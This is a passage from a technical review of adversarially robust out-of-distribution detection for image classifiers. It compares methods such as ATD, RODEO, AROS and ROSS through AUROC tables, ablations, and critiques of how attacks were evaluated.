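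The CIFAR-10 figures are probably too favourable to PRO. Stoica and colleagues computed gradients on the base scoring function, so their attack may not have accounted for PRO's steps. An attacker who knows about PRO can run those steps, take the gradient at the lowest-scoring image found, and use it to update the adversarial perturbation. This approximates an attack on the PRO score itself and favours images whose scores stay high throughout their neighbourhood.

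Stoica and colleagues also argue that PRO mainly resists attacks that lower scores, while ODIN mainly resists those that raise them. The evidence for this is mixed. On CIFAR-10, GEN without PRO is weaker when the attacker perturbs outliers. At 4/255, PRO improves GEN's AUROC by nearly the same amount under In (0.195) and Out (0.172). The gains differ clearly only at 8/255, where they are 0.300 under In and 0.070 under Out.

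A detection score based on stability can fail when the attack also targets stability. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) evaluated a score based on how consistent a network's decision remains when the image is altered. The task was to separate clean ID images from images perturbed to change their label, and the test included no outliers. Against ordinary PGD at 4/255, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.105 for MSP. When the attack also rewarded stability, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09 because the perturbed images had become more stable than the clean ones.

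Putting more weight on stability made that attack less successful at changing labels. Someone trying to get an outlier accepted doesn't need to change its label, so they might not face the same trade-off.

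## Detectors trained or smoothed on top of robust features

When the attacker perturbs both ID images and outliers at 8/255, the best fixed score on HAT features reaches an AUROC of only 0.415 on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues got 0.693 by training a detector on HAT features. Their adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) learns from perturbed ID images, perturbed outliers and generated outlier features, so the improvement could come from any of these or from the HAT features. Ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, separate some of the contributions.

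### A discriminator on frozen HAT features

ATD builds on OpenGAN, whose discriminator is trained against a generator that turns random numbers into fake examples. The detection score is the discriminator's output, the probability that an input is in-distribution.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues considered simply perturbing the ID images in this contest, but expected the discriminator to find perturbed images so hard that the generator could fool it without producing a wide range of outliers. They moved the contest from images to features, which have far fewer dimensions. A HAT network without its last layer computes the features $f_\theta(x)$ and stays frozen. The generator $G$ produces fake feature vectors, and the discriminator $D$ sees only features. Real outliers, photographs of food, stabilise the training. The objective is

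$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\log\Big(1-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(u+\delta)\big)\Big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(v))\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an ID image, $u$ a food photograph, $v$ a vector of random numbers, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The inner minimum and maximum are detector attacks on the training images. They change pixels, and their gradients pass through the discriminator and the frozen network, so the discriminator learns from feature shifts that an attacker can actually cause. ATD leaves the fake features unperturbed, on the grounds that a generator trained to fool the discriminator already produces adversarial examples.

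The table compares ATD with the best fixed HAT score in each column, which is not always the same score.

| ID data, attack budget | Detector | Clean | In | Out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best fixed score | 0.878 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Best fixed score | 0.878 | 0.740 | 0.764 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ATD | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.883 |
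| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best fixed score | 0.810 | 0.587 | 0.603 | 0.363 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ATD | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | Best fixed score | 0.710 | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.309 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | ATD | 0.883 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.635 |

ATD outperforms the fixed scores in every comparison, even though it was tested with 100 attack steps rather than ten. However, it had an advantage the fixed scores lacked, since its training used images of house numbers as validation outliers to choose the best discriminator.

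### What the ATD ablation separates

Azizmalayeri and colleagues varied the features and the discriminator's training on CIFAR-10:

| Features | Discriminator trained on | Clean | In | Out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Perturbed images | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
| HAT | Clean images | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.511 |
| None (the discriminator reads pixels) | Perturbed images | 0.923 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.560 |
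| HAT | Perturbed images | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATD fails almost completely with ordinary features. If a perturbation can move an outlier's features to where ID features lie, a discriminator that takes only features as input can't tell the outlier from ID data, however well it is trained. Clean AUROC also drops, presumably because the perturbed ID and outlier features overlap too much during training for the discriminator to learn a good boundary.

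A detector can gain robustness without a separately trained robust backbone. The discriminator that reads pixels has no such backbone, yet it reaches 0.560, slightly more than HAT features with a discriminator trained on clean images. Robustness seems to require some adversarial training of the layers that process the pixels. Starting from HAT features adds another 0.133, but part of this gain may come from the extra images on which the HAT network reportedly trained, or from its size, since ATD's discriminator is a simple network.

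The row with HAT features and clean training is the most informative about robust features. Its clean AUROC is 0.947, compared with 0.821 for OpenMax on HAT, and its AUROC under Both is 0.511, compared with 0.415. From clean to Both, AUROC drops by about the same amount for the two detectors (0.436 and 0.406), so clean outliers seem to have placed the boundary better without making the score more stable under attack. Training the discriminator on perturbed images left clean AUROC almost unchanged and reduced the drop to 0.250. Robust features therefore account for a good part of ATD's performance, but a detector trained on them with clean data is still only at chance when the attacker perturbs both groups.

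Two useful rows are missing. One would combine ordinary features with a discriminator trained on clean images. OpenGAN's feature-based version comes close, but it was evaluated in training mode, which makes its results hard to use. The other would perturb only the ID images or only the food photographs while training the discriminator. In the paper's two-dimensional toy example, perturbing only the outliers tightened the boundary around the ID points where outliers were present, which made the ID points easier to push across it.

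A test of ATOM, an earlier method that trains for robustness only on outliers, shows the same conflict. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its AUROC at 8/255 was 0.728 when the attacker perturbed outliers but 0.089 when the attacker perturbed ID images. The first figure is close to ATD's 0.739. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ATOM's AUROC was only 0.447 even when the attacker perturbed outliers.

### Training outliers close to the ID data

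Food photographs are an arbitrary stand-in for every input a detector might receive. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) argue that training outliers should be varied and close to the ID data but show something different. When they trained ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise as outliers, the detectors became notably worse at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10, especially under attack.

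They support this with a simple model. ID features follow a Gaussian centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Test outliers follow the same Gaussian centred at $a$, and training outliers the same one centred at $a'$, at an angle $\theta$ to $a$. The best robust classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between zero and $a'$. If an attack can move any point by a distance $\epsilon$, the error rates are

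$$\text{ID rejected: } 1-\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\Big), \qquad \text{outliers accepted: } 1-\Phi\Big(\|a\|\cos\theta-\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Take test outliers at a distance of 4, training outliers in the same direction, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. If the training outliers are also at 4, both error rates are 6.7%. If they are at 6, the boundary moves outwards, and the detector rejects only 0.6% of ID images but accepts 31% of the outliers.

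The model also shows why the variety of training outliers matters. The detector accepts outliers on the opposite side when all training outliers lie in one direction, but learns a closed boundary when they surround the ID data. A fixed score has to get its boundary from the ID data alone, which don't determine how far out the boundary should be.

RODEO makes its outliers from the ID images:

1. A word-embedding model finds words close to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and the method adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw".
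2. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, filters out words too close to the original class name.
3. The method adds noise to an ID image, going 30% to 60% of the way through a diffusion model's noising process. The diffusion model then removes the noise while gradients from CLIP steer the image towards one of the new words.
4. CLIP discards results that still match the original class too well.
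5. A classifier with one extra class for outliers trains adversarially on the ID images and the generated ones together.

The detection score is the output for the extra class. RODEO trains the whole network on outliers from the start, so it has no frozen backbone. The closest comparison is with ID-only adversarial training. Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both ID images and outliers at 8/255, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, and averaged the results over outlier sets similar to those in the 2022 comparison.

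| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Both | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-only adversarial training | 0.805 | 0.189 | 0.700 | 0.127 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.691 | 0.877 | 0.548 |
| RODEO | 0.932 | 0.695 | 0.881 | 0.647 |

The outliers improve AUROC under attack by about 0.5 on both datasets, but this gain comes from both a better boundary and changes to the features. RODEO and ATD are tied on CIFAR-10, so a frozen robust backbone is evidently one option among several. AutoAttack and a newer adaptive variant lowered RODEO's CIFAR-10 result by less than 0.01.

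The ablation keeps the adversarial training and changes the source of outliers. It uses a different task, in which one class is ID and the dataset's other classes are outliers. The figures are AUROCs with both groups attacked:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet pictures | 0.693 | 0.428 | 0.013 |
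| Dream-OOD (a rival image generator) | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.012 |
| RODEO | 0.702 | 0.946 | 0.686 |

On CIFAR-10, using ordinary ImageNet pictures as outliers works almost as well as RODEO's elaborate pipeline. RODEO's advantage is on digits and medical scans, where ImageNet pictures make poor outliers. Adversarial training on badly chosen outliers achieves very little, so "outlier-aware" methods can differ greatly in how well they work. RODEO also draws on a lot of outside knowledge, since its version of CLIP was trained on 67 million samples.

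### Stable dynamics and fake features

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, go back to a frozen backbone with ID-only adversarial training and use no real outliers at all. Their detector, AROS, fits a Gaussian to each class's features and draws random vectors from it. It keeps those with a density below a threshold as fake outliers. A further layer then treats each feature vector $z$ as the starting point of a system that evolves over time,

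$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z).$$

A final layer maps the end state to the probabilities of "ID" and "fake outlier". Its weight vectors are orthogonal, which is meant to keep the two groups' end states apart.

A point $z^\star$ with $h(z^\star)=0$ is an equilibrium, where the system stays put. Lyapunov's theory calls it asymptotically stable if states that start close enough stay close and eventually return to it. AROS tries to make ID features and fake outliers stable equilibria, so that the dynamics undo small shifts caused by an attacker. A sufficient condition concerns the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$ at $z^\star$: every diagonal entry must be negative and larger in size than the other entries of its row combined. The training loss adds three penalties to cross-entropy. One makes $h$ small at the training features, and the other two push the matrix towards this condition. (The published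 formula rewards *positive* diagonal entries, which is presumably a misprint.)

The theory guarantees that features return to the equilibrium only if they start within some neighbourhood of it. It doesn't give the neighbourhood's size, and a perturbation of 8/255 may move the features outside it. The penalty also encourages the required condition but doesn't ensure it, and applies only around training features. If the idea works as intended, a robust backbone should help by keeping the initial feature shift small.

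Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both groups at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, with the same number of steps and restarts as RODEO's evaluation. Each cell gives the clean AUROC, then the AUROC under the Both attack.

| Version | CIFAR-10 (outliers: CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-100 (outliers: CIFAR-10) | ImageNet (outliers: textures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 0.882 / 0.801 | 0.743 / 0.670 | 0.783 / 0.692 |
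| Ordinary backbone | 0.901 / 0.567 | 0.752 / 0.418 | 0.819 / 0.360 |
| Cross-entropy only, no stability penalties | 0.814 / 0.176 | 0.684 / 0.127 | 0.764 / 0.188 |
| No orthogonal layer | 0.856 / 0.673 | 0.669 / 0.571 | 0.754 / 0.607 |
| No low-density sampling | 0.853 / 0.765 | 0.705 / 0.613 | 0.761 / 0.674 |
| Full AROS with extra data | 0.904 / 0.816 | 0.757 / 0.681 | 0.792 / 0.704 |

The adversarially trained backbone improves the detector's performance under attack by 0.23 to 0.33 and lowers it on clean images by 0.01 to 0.04. The stability penalties help considerably more. Without them, the detector does worse under attack than fixed scores on the same study's adversarially trained classifier. Of these scores, the Mahalanobis distance gets 0.814 / 0.256 on CIFAR-10 and OpenMax gets 0.824 / 0.278.

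The clean AUROC equals the Mahalanobis score's, which may be a coincidence, but one would expect the two to be close. The fake outliers come from Gaussians fitted to ID features, so they contain little information about outliers that a Gaussian-based distance doesn't already use. The default density threshold of 0.001 is also odd. In 512 dimensions, a Gaussian with unit variance has a density of about $10^{-204}$ even at its centre, so every draw would qualify as an outlier, while with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically none would. Unless the method rescales the densities, the threshold hardly distinguishes typical draws from unusual ones, which might explain why removing this sampling step lowers performance so little.

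AROS is surprisingly robust. On CIFAR-10 it loses only 0.081 under an attack on both groups, and its FPR95 rises from 39% to 45%. Even on an ordinary backbone it keeps 0.567, although the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network falls to 0.043 in the same study. Features this fragile should be very hard to repair afterwards, as they were for ATD's discriminator.

The dynamics may really pull the features back, or they may hide useful gradients from the attack, since a layer that sends nearby states to the same end point is nearly flat there. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, lowered the result only to 0.789, and its adaptive variant to 0.764. This is some evidence against hidden gradients, but the adaptive variant's lower result shows that 1,000 steps of PGD had not found the worst perturbations. A good further test would be to compute perturbations against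 the Mahalanobis distance on the same backbone and apply them to AROS.

The same question arises for classifiers with stabilised dynamics that were trained without real or fake outliers. Mirzaei and Mathis applied fixed scores to several of them. With OpenMax, SODEF, whose stability penalties AROS borrows, reached 0.828 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.653 under Both. A similar network without stability constraints reached 0.838 and 0.142. If SODEF's result holds up against better attacks, a post-hoc score on an ID-only classifier can stay well above chance under Both at 8/255, but this takes more than standard adversarial training.

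### Why the gains don't add up across papers

The ablations of ATD and AROS seem to disagree. When the robust features are replaced, ATD fails but AROS still scores 0.567. A detector trained on robust features without further protection scores 0.511 in one paper and 0.176 in the other. Too many other things differ between the papers to attribute this gap to ATD's use of real outliers.

The choice of test outliers alone makes a large difference to AUROC. ATD's AUROC under Both on CIFAR-10 is 0.693 in its own paper, averaged over eight outlier sets that include handwritten digits, but 0.371 when Mirzaei and Mathis retested it with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. RODEO's AUROC similarly fell from 0.695 to 0.378, though it was 0.851 on LSUN scenes. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the higher published figures to easier test sets. However, their ALOE and ATD results on LSUN and iSUN are identical to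 the last digit whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the ID data, which suggests a copying error.

The backbones also differ, since ATD uses HAT and AROS uses standard adversarial training. In addition, the same improvement in a detector can produce a large AUROC gain in one paper and a small one in another, depending on the starting AUROC. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores follow Gaussians with the same spread, widening the gap between their means from zero to one standard deviation raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76, while widening it from two to three raises AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.98.

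ATD and RODEO share several authors, and Mirzaei led both RODEO and AROS, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Within each paper, however, standard adversarial training on ID data alone, combined with fixed scores, performs far worse than the full method.

### Smoothing without a robust backbone

Another way to steady a score is to average out its local variation. Stoica and colleagues do this in ROSS, their synergistic smoothing detector from 2026, which needs no training and no outliers. It adds Gaussian noise to an image 25 times, computes an existing score such as GEN for each copy, and takes the median $m$. It also computes the median absolute deviation $d$, the typical distance of the 25 scores from their median. The final score is

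$$s_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right),$$

where $S_{95}$ is a threshold that 95% of ID validation images exceed and $\lambda = 0.05$. Images above the threshold get a bonus for stability. Images below it get none, because some outliers have low but very stable scores.

The amount of noise sets the balance between clean and attacked detection. With GEN on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 40 steps of PGD, the AUROCs were:

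| Noise (standard deviation) | Clean | 4/255, In | 4/255, Out | 8/255, In | 8/255, Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.660 | 0.557 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.711 | 0.667 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.847 | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

At 8/255, GEN alone scored 0.260 under In and 0.035 under Out, so the default setting is a big improvement, and it protects both groups about equally. The bottom row shows the limit of the approach, because the attack hardly affects the detector there, but the detector hardly separates clean ID images from clean OOD images either. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the default setting stays below chance at 8/255 (0.437 and 0.439).

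These figures are probably too high because the main attack, as with PRO, follows the gradient of the base score and ignores the noise. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS itself, using five noisy copies at 4/255, and found it weaker by about 0.03 AUROC. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the simpler attack instead, so the weaker result means the adaptive attack was poorly optimised. Using more noisy copies per step should improve it. An attacker could also target the stability bonus. Reducing $d$ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the multiplier on the part of the score above the threshold from 2 to 11.

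Median smoothing has a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak here. If an attacker moves an image by a Euclidean distance $\ell$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the new median can't exceed the $\Phi(\ell/\sigma)$ quantile of the original noisy scores. For a CIFAR image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, a per-pixel budget of 1/255 allows $\ell = 0.22$, which puts the limit at roughly the 98.5th percentile. A budget of 8/255 allows $\ell = 1.74$, or 17 standard deviations, and the limit is practically the highest score that any noise could produce.

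The stability signal's contribution is also doubtful. With GEN on clean CIFAR-10 images, ROSS beats the median alone only slightly (0.847 against 0.837). Stability alone gives AUROCs of 0.344 and 0.384 with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as ID data, so the ID images' scores usually varied more than the outliers'. The reported attack results don't include the median alone, so they can't separate the effect of smoothing from that of the bonus.

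All of these networks had ordinary training, so the results don't show what smoothing would add to robust features. A robust backbone might well help, because it should tolerate the noise better and keep the noisy scores closer together, tightening the percentile limits. But it would often start with a lower clean AUROC. Testing this would require running ROSS on matched ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with an attack that averages gradients over many noisy copies.
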